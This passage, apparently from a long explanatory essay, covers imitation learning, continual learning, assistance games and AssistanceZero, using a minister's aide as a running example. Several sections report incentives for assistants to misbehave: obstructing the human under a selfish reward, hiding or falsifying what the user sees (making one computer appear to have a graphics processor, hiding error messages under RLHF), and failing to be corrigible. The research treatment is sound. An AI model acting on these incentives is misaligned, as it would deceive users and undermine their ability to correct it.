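Plain copying accounts for most of the improvement. DAgger added 4.4 points, or about 20 tasks, for the smaller model and 6.4 points for the larger. The low RL scores are weak evidence about RL in general, because those models trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on a set of 2,338. Copying taught the outward form of the work most quickly. The smaller model submitted a solution on 52 percent of tasks before training and on 98 percent after SFT, although most of the solutions were wrong.

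Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's choices were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With SFT, the difference shrank at first and then grew as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed small. We would expect this if the recordings had stopped covering the situations where the student went wrong.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that also worked. The student begins a repair, and an expert model takes over at a random turn and finishes it. In one run, the student searched for the bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs that passed every test, and trained the student only on the expert's part. The resulting models solved 13 to 14 percent more tasks than models trained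 on complete expert runs.

However, training on the student's own runs could make the model considerably worse, even when the researchers kept only the successful ones. Some students repeatedly reread the same files before stumbling on an answer, and training reinforced the habit. So the benefit came from the correction, not simply from using situations the student had encountered itself.

### How close is this to supervised practice?

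On-policy correction gives a program much of what the surgical residents missed at the robot's console. The learner acts, makes its own mistakes, and sees what an expert would do in the situations that result. In Li and colleagues' method, the teacher also gives up control gradually, as a senior surgeon does in open surgery. The takeovers in Lauffer and colleagues' work are more like a surgeon taking back the controls, except that the student then learns from the takeover.

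But the learner receives only the expert's action. It cannot ask why, or explain that it was aiming at something else. If the expert heard the chief of staff's phone call and the learner did not, the expert's corrections will depend on the call just as the demonstrations did, so practice will not supply the missing information. The expert may also be less sure of the right answer than usual, as when an aide who has never given the port's owners a wrong figure has to withdraw one.

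Practice also requires feedback on mistakes. A learner repairing software can run the program and see it fail without harming anyone. When the task is briefing the minister, the feedback has to come from her, so either she puts up with some bad briefings or someone plays her part realistically enough for the corrections to be worth learning.

### Can a frozen copy keep learning?

An aide who works for the minister for five years grows in the job. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before anyone uses it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that such a model cannot reproduce this kind of growth, however many examples of it the model has copied.

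Byrnes imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, watching another program learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The transformer is trained to predict each move, and then its weights are fixed. It may well play as skillfully as the program it watched. Over the next ten million moves, the other program would keep improving and discover strategies the transformer had never seen, but Byrnes thinks the transformer would not. The other program improves by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to work out the effect of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity.

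An ideal imitator that could consider every possible algorithm would eventually find the learning algorithm itself and run it. Training a transformer searches only the much narrower set of things a transformer can compute with fixed weights. Byrnes concludes that, in practice, the only way to find out what millions of steps of learning produce is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one. A language model may be able to imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a well-known subject, but not the process of learning during that month.

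Byrnes's claim is about new ways of understanding things, which build on one another over months or years. He accepts that a model can imitate a small amount of learning while it reads its prompt, and he leaves open how much of the best models' ability comes from imitation. He does not conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they could never reach superintelligence.

### Long memories and written notes

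The first reply is that a model doesn't need new weights if its prompt can include everything that has happened so far. Through in-context learning, a model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The prompt could include the minister's past requests, the briefings she received and her reactions to them, and the model could adjust to her without further training.

Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not solve difficult problems that go beyond the book. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones below. The book's later ideas make sense only to a reader who has absorbed the earlier ones, and too many of them depend on one another to be absorbed in a single pass.

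Critics of the argument point out that each word a model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a chain of written steps can be much longer than the stack of layers. The model could write an explanation of matrices using concepts it has already learned, then use that explanation to work out the next idea, and reward could train it to write notes that help it with later steps. Byrnes replies that such notes are just like more textbook pages, which the same unchanged weights must interpret from scratch every time.

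Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes also cited a general impression among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new concepts. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reported an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof introduced a new construction, which weakens the mathematicians' impression as evidence, but it does not settle what copying alone can achieve.

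In the test with five levers, a policy with fixed weights used feedback to find the correct lever, so a frozen network can learn at least something about its situation. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on recordings of other programs learning simple tasks, and reported that it then improved at new tasks without changing its weights. Byrnes doubts that it had learned how to learn, because the new tasks were so similar to the old ones. He proposes a stricter test, in which the recordings end before the teacher has finished improving, to see whether the copy improves beyond the best performance they contain.

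One reader of Byrnes's post tried something similar, training a small network to copy a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network watched 50 plays at a time and kept learning up to the hundredth play. The method requires only a few running totals, so we can learn little from this result about forming new concepts.

Much of what an aide learns about a minister is closer to the slot machines than to linear algebra. A language model already has the concepts to understand that small print makes her carsick, or that she no longer trusts the finance ministry's figures. A more important limit for tacit judgment is that a model's notes can contain only what it can put into words. Keeping the old briefings and her reactions in the prompt partly avoids this, since the model may pick up a pattern from them that it could not state. It still has to notice which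 of several thousand pages matter on a given morning.

### Training the copy again

The other reply is that developers could change the weights by retraining the assistant every few months on what has happened since the last time. Byrnes accepts this as a way of learning, but says the learning would come from the program that collects the data and runs the training, not from anything the model had imitated. The source of the learning matters little to the minister, who only wants an assistant that gets to know her.

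A model may lose old abilities as it gains new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning (RL) caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for similar gains on the new task. They traced the difference to RL's use of on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates during training. Removing another feature of RL, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, usually changed little. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

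Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the choice of training settings largely caused the forgetting seen with SFT. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the highest score on the new task, and those tend to change the model more than necessary. In one comparison, smaller updates on smaller batches of examples lowered SFT's score on the new task by 1.03 points but reduced its losses on old tasks by 9.27 points. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most, and with other settings it matched RL on the new task and forgot essentially nothing. Chen and colleagues had tried smaller updates too, but their model then learned the new task less well. Self-distillation on the model's own attempts remained safe from forgetting over a wider range of settings, so on-policy data seems to make forgetting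 easier to avoid without being necessary.

Training a model on some of its own answers to earlier tasks also helps preserve its performance on them. In the hardest test in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on a series of tasks lowered scores on the earlier ones by an average of 13.9 points. Mixing in the model's own answers reduced the drop to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1 percent, and to 0.65 points with 10 percent.

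Some designs let a model keep learning between rounds of training. Google researchers replaced some of the fixed layers in a Llama 3 model with layers that keep changing as the model reads, some quickly and some slowly. The model then learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, but a version with layers that changed at three different speeds kept nearly all of it. Such a system would need separate changing weights for each person it served, which would cost more than running one fixed model for everybody.

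These methods don't determine what the assistant should learn from. If developers retrained it on all the briefings it had written, it would learn to repeat the bad ones as well as the good, as the software students did when they trained on their own meandering runs. Somebody has to mark which briefings served the minister's purpose, and the minister herself may often not know.

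## How does an assistant that plans around an unknown goal work?

The minister often can't tell which of her briefings served her best. In a simulation, however, researchers choose the goal, so a program can use it to score everything an assistant does. The assistant doesn't see the goal when it acts and has to infer it from what the simulated person does.

### One goal, two players

An assistance game describes this situation mathematically. Its main parts are:

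- the states *s* that the world can be in, such as which papers are on the minister's desk;
- two sets of actions, one for the human (*a*ᴴ) and one for the assistant (*a*ᴿ, where R stands for "robot");
- the goals the human might have, of which θ is the real one;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players receive.

The game also needs a rule for how actions change the state and a starting probability for each state and goal. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the human knows θ. Together they try to make the expected value of

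Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ)

as large as possible, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward depends on the real goal, not on the human's opinion of the assistant, so the assistant gains nothing from a briefing that impresses the minister but serves her badly.

The idea is older than current language models. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), which expands a 2007 conference paper of the same name, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues describe a person who picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, from a finite set. The assistant isn't told the goal, but it watches each step and takes turns with the person. One of their assistants watched people click through folders on a computer and offered shortcuts to the folder they seemed to want. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, with fixed behavior that need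 not be optimal.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat the person as a player alongside the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her behavior, but it assumes she acts as if nobody were watching, which leaves out teaching. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no idea of her preferences would conclude only that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), this incentive to be informative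 is why the method is called "cooperative".

### Why it becomes one agent's problem

Suppose we fix how the human behaves, with a human model π_H(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ) that gives the probability of each human action under each goal. Only the assistant then has any choices to make. The goal becomes a hidden fact about the environment, and each human action is a clue to it. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem for a single agent that can't see everything that matters. After each human action, the assistant updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

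*b*′(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) π_H(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ).

The assistant doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the goal, so it avoids the self-delusion of the clone, which became more certain it had the right file each time it sent one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can act optimally using only the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal, so an aide who had updated correctly on the old emails would no longer need them.

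Finding the best strategy is still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. But their proof relies on strange cases in which the assistant learns almost nothing from the person's actions until it is too late. They also studied an easier version in which the assistant makes offers that the person can ignore without penalty. The assistant can then make whichever offer the person is most likely to accept next. On average, the number of extra offers it misses, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of the initial uncertainty. For eight equally likely folders the entropy is 3 bits, so it misses at most three more. If each folder has one predictable route, every wrong offer rules out at least half of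 the remaining probability.

A fixed human model also doesn't account for people who adjust to their assistant over months. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study games that the same two players repeat many times, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for them.

### The minister's annex

As before, the minister who asks for "something on the port dispute" wants a short note with probability 0.6 and a full file with probability 0.4. The right document is worth +1, the wrong one −1, and asking first is worth 0.8. If the assistant is right about the document with probability *p*, sending it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. This exceeds 0.8 only when *p* is above 0.9, so the assistant should ask whenever it is less confident than that.

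Now suppose the minister opens last week's draft and deletes an annex. The human model gives this a probability of 0.8 if she wants something short and 0.1 if she wants the full file. The belief in "short" becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 0.92.

| What the assistant has seen | Belief in "short" | Value of sending the likelier document | Value of asking | Best choice |
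|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 | Ask |
| She deletes the annex | 92% | 0.85 | 0.80 | Send the note |
| She leaves the annex in | 25% | 0.50 | 0.80 | Ask |

The assistant can also look ahead. She will delete the annex with probability 0.52, so waiting to see what she does and then following the table has an expected value of 0.52 × 0.846 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.824. Waiting is better than asking immediately if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.024.

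The stakes determine how sure the assistant must be to act without asking, so nobody has to write a rule about when to ask. If the wrong papers would lose 9 points instead of 1, say because the port's owners would notice, the assistant would need to be 98 percent sure. It would then ask even after the minister had deleted the annex. A clone of the informed aide would keep guessing whatever the stakes.

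The figures 0.8 and 0.1 in the calculation come from the human model. An experienced aide knows that a deleted annex means something but might struggle to say how much. So the planner still needs some of the aide's tacit knowledge, in the form of predictions about the minister.

### How AssistanceZero searches

We can calculate by hand when there are two possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each goal is a house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where every location holds one of ten block types, including air. The player can see the plan of the house, but the assistant can't. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns both of them +1, and doing so incorrectly earns both of them −1.

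The first attempt used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly from its scores. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. An untrained assistant puts most blocks in the wrong place, so early training mainly teaches it to stop building. It also has to learn two things at once, guessing the house and acting on that guess, from a score that depends partly on what the player does.

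AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search has to know where a move leads and what it earns. In the house-building game, the next state depends on the player's action and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game, *h*, and has four outputs, called heads:

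- The policy head gives a probability to each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head predicts which type of block belongs at each location.
- The human-action head predicts what the player will do next.

Before each move, the assistant runs a number of imagined games, 100 during training. Each goes as follows:

1. From the current history, the search picks the assistant action *a* with the largest value of *Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* π(*a* | *h*) √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*)). Here *Q* is the average result of that action so far, *N*(*h*) counts all the tries from this point and *N*(*h*, *a*) the tries of this action. The second term favors actions that the policy head likes but the search has seldom tried.
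2. The search draws a player action from the human-action head.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the goal head considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it arrives at a history it has not visited before, where it asks the network for new predictions.
5. It passes the result back to every action along the way.

The assistant then favors the actions that the search tried most often. Because the goal head makes a new prediction after each imagined player action, the search can account for what the player's next move will reveal about the house. For example, the assistant may do better to dig the foundation, which almost any house needs, until it has seen where the walls go.

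For training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated player, and the network then learns to reduce a sum of five penalties, each with its own weight:

1. the difference between the policy head's probabilities and those the search arrived at;
2. the squared error of the value head's estimate;
3. −log *p*(θ | *h*), which is small when the goal head gave the real house a high probability;
4. the difference between the goal head's current predictions and those it made when the game took place;
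5. −log *p*(*a*ᴴ | *h*), which is small when the human-action head predicted what the player did.

The fourth penalty was added because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The last is the behavior-cloning penalty, applied to the player's actions. The first is also a kind of imitation, since it trains the policy head to copy the search. After training, the policy head did about as well without the search as with it, so the finished planner can run on the policy head alone.

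This copying avoids the imitation gap because the search and the policy head use the same history. Training uses the real house only to check the goal head's predictions and to calculate the score. A developer can therefore use privileged information to grade an assistant's guesses without using it to choose the actions that the assistant will copy.

### Imitation inside the planner

The simulated player matters as much as the search. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of human players, using recordings of 18 sessions in which five people built houses. Some models planned the fastest way to build the house, and others imitated the recordings with behavior cloning. The most useful models combined the two approaches using piKL, a method Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022 to model strong but human-like play in games.

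piKL runs the same kind of tree search, but takes its first guesses about good moves from the cloned policy. The result is roughly the policy that maximizes

expected reward − λ × (distance from the cloned policy),

where λ sets how much the model should stay like a person. The table compares three of the models with the people themselves. Prediction error is the average of −log *p* over the moves people made when building alone, so lower is better.

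| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (planning only) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The planning model built far faster than any person and predicted people's moves badly. The clone predicted single moves best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated over the session. piKL predicted single moves slightly less accurately than the clone but came close to people's overall pace. Assistants trained with piKL players worked best when the researchers paired them with other simulated players, while those trained with purely reward-seeking players did worst.

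So this planner learned about people largely by imitation. Unlike the newcomer in the minister's office, who copies the aide, its human model copies the person in the minister's position. The planner therefore needs recordings of what principals do, which may be easier to collect than demonstrations of good help. The simulated player was unrealistic in one way, because piKL planned every move as though the assistant would do nothing. It therefore never acted just to show the assistant something, unlike the person making office supplies.

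### When the model of the person or the goal is wrong

Suppose the minister deletes every annex because she reads on her phone. Then the deletion is not evidence that she wants a note, and the chance that she does is still 60 percent. But the assistant treats it as evidence, puts the chance at 92 percent, and sends the note without asking. It expects a reward of 0.85, but the average reward for sending the note is actually 0.2, compared with 0.8 for asking. A wrong model of the human is dangerous partly because it can make the assistant too confident to ask the question that would expose the mistake.

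One remedy is to make the assistant uncertain about its model of the human as well. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the minister deletes every annex out of habit, the probability of a deletion rises from 0.1 to 0.55 when she wants the full file, and from 0.8 to 0.9 when she wants something short. After a deletion, the assistant's belief that she wants something short rises only to 71 percent, so it asks her. The drawback is that it asks an unnecessary question whenever the deletion really did signal that she wanted something short.

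The list of possible goals may also be wrong. If the minister hopes to postpone the meeting and needs no briefing, an assistant that considers only notes and files can't discover this by updating its beliefs, because it divides all its probability among the goals on its list. In Minecraft, the researchers had every house plan and an exact count of misplaced blocks. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing task descriptions to serve as goals, prompting one model to play the person, and having another judge whether the task got done. If the judge's standard for briefings is poor, a better planner will only meet that poor standard more reliably.

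Keeping options open gives some protection. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistant that will learn the real goal only after some time. The best strategy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to serve a range of possible goals later. An aide following this strategy would not accept the port owners' offer before the minister had explained what she wanted, even if accepting suited what she most likely wanted. But the aide still needs some idea of which options the minister might want later.

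Simplifying the reward can also create a danger. When PPO failed, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, because the player's blocks made the score noisy. This helped slightly, but they warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Suppose a house needs ten more blocks, of which the player would place six and the assistant four. Under the shared reward, the assistant has no reason to stop the player, since the ten blocks earn 10 whoever places them. If only its own blocks count, it earns 4 by cooperating and 10 by getting in the player's way and placing all ten itself.

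### Hiding information in order to help

Even an assistant with exactly the right goal may have a reason to limit what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the world. They say an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects and reward but given the human more information. They found three incentives for the assistant to interfere.

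The assistant may hide information because it has no other way to convey something it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the machine, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that any version the user picks will work. A user who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can send messages freely, it never needs to hide anything for this reason.

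The assistant may also have a reason to alter what the human sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers, neither of which has a graphics processor, and always picks the one she likes better. An assistant that will later make similar choices for her could make one computer look as though it had a graphics processor, then see which she picks. In the ministry, the assistant would tell the minister that a note and a file were ready when there were really two notes. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. A minister who didn't know the policy would surely call it deception. The incentive disappears if the human and the assistant can freely tell each other what they know, or if the human takes the assistant's need for information into account when choosing.

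The third incentive comes from human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values. A summary says only which setting is better, so the user expects that setting to be worth 4, the average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when the difference in value, *v*, is larger, picking the better option with probability *e*ᵛ/(*e*ᵛ + 1). With the summary, the user earns 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 on average. With the manual, she earns (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999)/2 = 3.86, because she makes more mistakes when the difference is small. The gap is slight, and it depends on this model of human error.

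Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, the pair never needs interference to do as well as possible. In one case, the best assistant turns error messages back on before installing a program, so that the user can see whether the installation worked. RLHF, which rewards responses that raters like, can give an assistant a reason to hide the same messages. But a minister's aide often does know more than she does, and messages take her time to read. For these reasons, they expect interference to matter in practice, and in their experiments the incentive to interfere grew as the assistant knew more that the human didn't.

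### Leaving the decisions to the person

Several of these problems arise because the assistant has to guess a goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to help without guessing one. They trained it to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions influence what happens afterward. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the person's next action and the future, meaning how much better we could predict the future if we knew the action.

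This quantity can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. If the next line of a program is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence. So the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To prepare each training example, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how probable the following text was. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and fine-tuned the assistant to reproduce it.

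The training is therefore still imitation, with a rule for when to stop copying. The 4,138 example programs were written by another language model rather than by people, and nobody had checked them for correctness. Of 18 programmers, 14 said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. The programmers accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. A simulated programmer reached correct solutions more often with this assistant than with ones fine-tuned to continue for a fixed or random length. All the tasks were competition problems, and ordinary software may be harder to predict.

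In the minister's office, an assistant of this kind would fill in the date, the attendees' names and the standard opening, then stop where a note and a file begin to differ. This is safe, but it leaves undone the work that requires the aide's judgment. The assistant also has no reason to notice the port's lawyer on the invitation, unless the name helps it predict the next words.

Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes and learned to increase the user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the grids than under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps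 reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so nobody else can find one. The losses varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on identical grids, and more capable assistants did not always cause more of them. An assistant that infers goals could do the same harm if its reward leaves out other people.

### Can the person still steer?

An assistant is corrigible if people can correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a reasonable goal-inferring assistant can fail to be corrigible in a very simple task. A person and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and two blocks remain. The person places one and the robot places the other. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

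Suppose the person wants shape A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if working alone, so it expects someone who wants A to make this move every time and someone who wants B to make it half the time. Its belief in A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes shape B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the person has no way to get shape A.

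Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person is choosing with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted B would do slightly better to start by placing a block on top, because that makes the goal clear to the robot. If the person places a block at the side instead, the robot concludes that they want A. The robot becomes certain after one move, and the person can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first.

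They prove that this works when each goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the person. Many goals will not meet these conditions. Other researchers have worried that such a robot depends too heavily on people choosing their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot gives people more control whether or not they do.

The block example suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose 20 percent of users want A, the rest want B, and none of them know the convention. The literal robot builds the wrong shape for the 20 percent who want A. The other robot builds the wrong shape for the half of B users who happen to start at the side, or 40 percent of all users. Those users can learn to start on top, but nothing the users who want A learn will help them with the literal robot. Which robot is better therefore depends on whether people will use it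 long enough to learn, as a minister who works with the same assistant for years probably will.

### Is imitation safer?

A developer might conclude from these dangers that an imitator is the safer choice. It copies what helpers have done, so it is unlikely to offer the minister a false choice or lock her out of a draft. A planner searches for whatever scores highest in its model, including actions no helper has ever tried, and some of those may score highly only because the model is wrong. The argument is strongest for rare and drastic actions. If no aide has ever signed a lease in the minister's name, an imitator will give that action almost no probability, whereas a planner has to learn from its reward that signing one would be a disaster.

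*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) includes a small comparison of two assistants with the same beliefs about which gem a person wanted in a maze of locked doors. The planner chose the action with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals. The random assistant drew one goal according to its probability and followed the best plan for it, much as the perfect clone picks between a note and a file. In the one problem of this kind where the beliefs were inaccurate, the planner failed and the random assistant sometimes helped. But when the quickest route to the most likely gem would have put another gem out of reach, the planner kept both within reach, and the random assistant was less safe. The comparison tests the value of averaging over goals, but it doesn't test the value of staying close to what people do,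 because neither assistant had learned from human helpers.

Staying close to human behavior protects the minister only if the clone knows what the helper it copied knew. The informed aide sent files without asking because the chief of staff had phoned. A clone that does the same without such a call is guessing, and because the action looks normal, it is less likely to attract attention than an unusual one.

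Developers could combine the two methods by penalizing a planning assistant for departing from an imitator, as piKL does for the simulated player. The effect would depend on whom the imitator had copied. An imitator of the informed aide would almost never ask questions, so a strong penalty would stop the planner from asking even when it calculated that asking was better. A penalty based on an aide who saw only the request would still discourage drastic actions but leave the planner free to ask.

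## Do planning assistants help more than imitators in direct tests?

A planning assistant should do better than an imitator when good help depends on clues that demonstrations rarely cover. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in their Minecraft game, where only the player can see the plan of the house. They compared two imitators with an assistant trained using AssistanceZero, their planning method.

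The researchers trained the imitators in stages that resemble the training of a language model. In pretraining, a network that couldn't see the building plan learned to predict the next move of a player building alone. This network was the first imitator, and it works rather like autocomplete. To make the second, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the pretrained network to copy an experienced Minecraft player who had helped other people build. All three assistants then helped the same simulated player build houses that had not appeared in training. The table counts each block the player placed or broke as one action.

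| Assistant | House finished | Player's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Planning-trained | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The planning-trained assistant saved the player 66 actions, or 27 percent. The SFT assistant saved four, which is about the margin of error.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the SFT assistant, with the planning-trained assistant, and with an experienced human player who could not see the plan either. The order of the last four varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the SFT assistant at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, the planning-trained assistant at 3.1, and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed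 significantly fewer actions with the planning-trained assistant than alone.

Participants were most impressed by how the planning-trained assistant learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others, much as a good aide who sees the minister cross out one boastful adjective will take out the rest. Under the game's scoring, breaking a block is worthwhile once the assistant estimates that the block is more likely wrong than right. A single correction to the top row raised that estimated probability for every other block in the row.

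This is close to the test of responsiveness, because one piece of evidence about the goal changed what the assistant did in places the player had not touched. Another result suggests that the assistant was using such evidence, and that general knowledge of what houses look like was not enough. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a version without the part of the network that carries information forward from earlier steps, the share of the house it built fell from about 25 percent to roughly zero.

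### How fair was the Minecraft comparison?

The SFT assistant had very little help to copy in a game with more than 20,000 possible actions. It learned from nine building sessions with a single helper, since the other nine recorded sessions had no helper. The planning-trained assistant practiced for about 8.2 million steps with a simulated player.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best, to get the most out of the nine sessions. But no setting could supply situations missing from those sessions, such as a wall that is too tall in a house of an unfamiliar shape. Nine sessions were too few in this experiment, and nobody has tested whether far more, such as 900, would be enough.

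One strength of the nine sessions was that the human helper had never seen the plan, so the SFT assistant was copying someone with no more information than it had. Pretraining lacked this strength because its 10,000 games came from a cloned player who could see the plan, which the researchers then deleted from the recordings. The pretrained network therefore resembled the clone of the informed aide, since it had learned the average of what a player would do under many different plans. The researchers made it favor its most probable actions, so it placed a block when the next one was obvious and otherwise did little. It was also predicting the player's own next move, while a good helper often does something else, such as starting on the opposite wall.

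This kind of pretraining provides much less than a language model's pretraining does. The cloned player had learned from only 18 sessions, whereas a language model is trained on text by millions of people, some of it written to help someone. A language model may therefore need far fewer demonstrations of good help.

The reward also favored the planning-trained assistant, which learned from the exact count of misplaced blocks at every step. The SFT assistant never used this count. If the reward came instead from someone who judged briefings and overrated long files, the planning-trained assistant would learn to send long files, but an assistant that imitated a good aide would not.

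An exact score was not enough by itself, though, since PPO, the method the researchers tried first, also learned from exact scores. With a simulated player based on behavior cloning, the best PPO assistant built 7.2 percent of the house and AssistanceZero built 27.0 percent. Even that PPO assistant needed a modified reward and extra training in placing blocks. With the ordinary shared reward, PPO built at most 2.2 percent. Training PPO to predict the house as well did not improve on its best result. Apparently, predicting the goal helps only if the assistant uses the prediction to choose its actions. PPO also had less practice, about 4.9 million steps, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

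Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on human preferences, which would have been closer to how developers finish training a commercial chatbot. Raters usually compare two replies to the same message. In Minecraft they would have had to compare single moves, more than half of which are walking, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The researchers also noted that in language models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone often performs nearly as well as the full process. The study therefore compares planning with only the first stage of ordinary assistant training and does not show how planning compares with the full process.

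### Copying the search

Once trained, the AssistanceZero assistant no longer needed search. Using only its network, it built 27.3 percent of the house, compared with 27.0 percent with search, and the simulated player needed 158 actions either way. Without search, the best assistant in the study was also an imitator, because its network had learned by copying a planner instead of a person.

Like the human helper, the search had no access to the real plan, so its moves could teach the network when to hold back as well as how to build. But it provided better training data in several ways. It demonstrated moves in situations the assistant reached through its own mistakes, as an expert does in on-policy training. It gave a probability for every possible move, while a recording of a person shows only the move made. Because it could run without rest, it also produced millions of demonstrations,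 which improved as the network did.

The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. Researchers could test this by recording the finished assistant at work and training a new network on those recordings alone, first on nine sessions and then on thousands. If the new network became helpful with enough recordings, we could attribute the SFT assistant's failure largely to a shortage of examples. If it didn't, the finished assistant's practice on its own mistakes would look more important.

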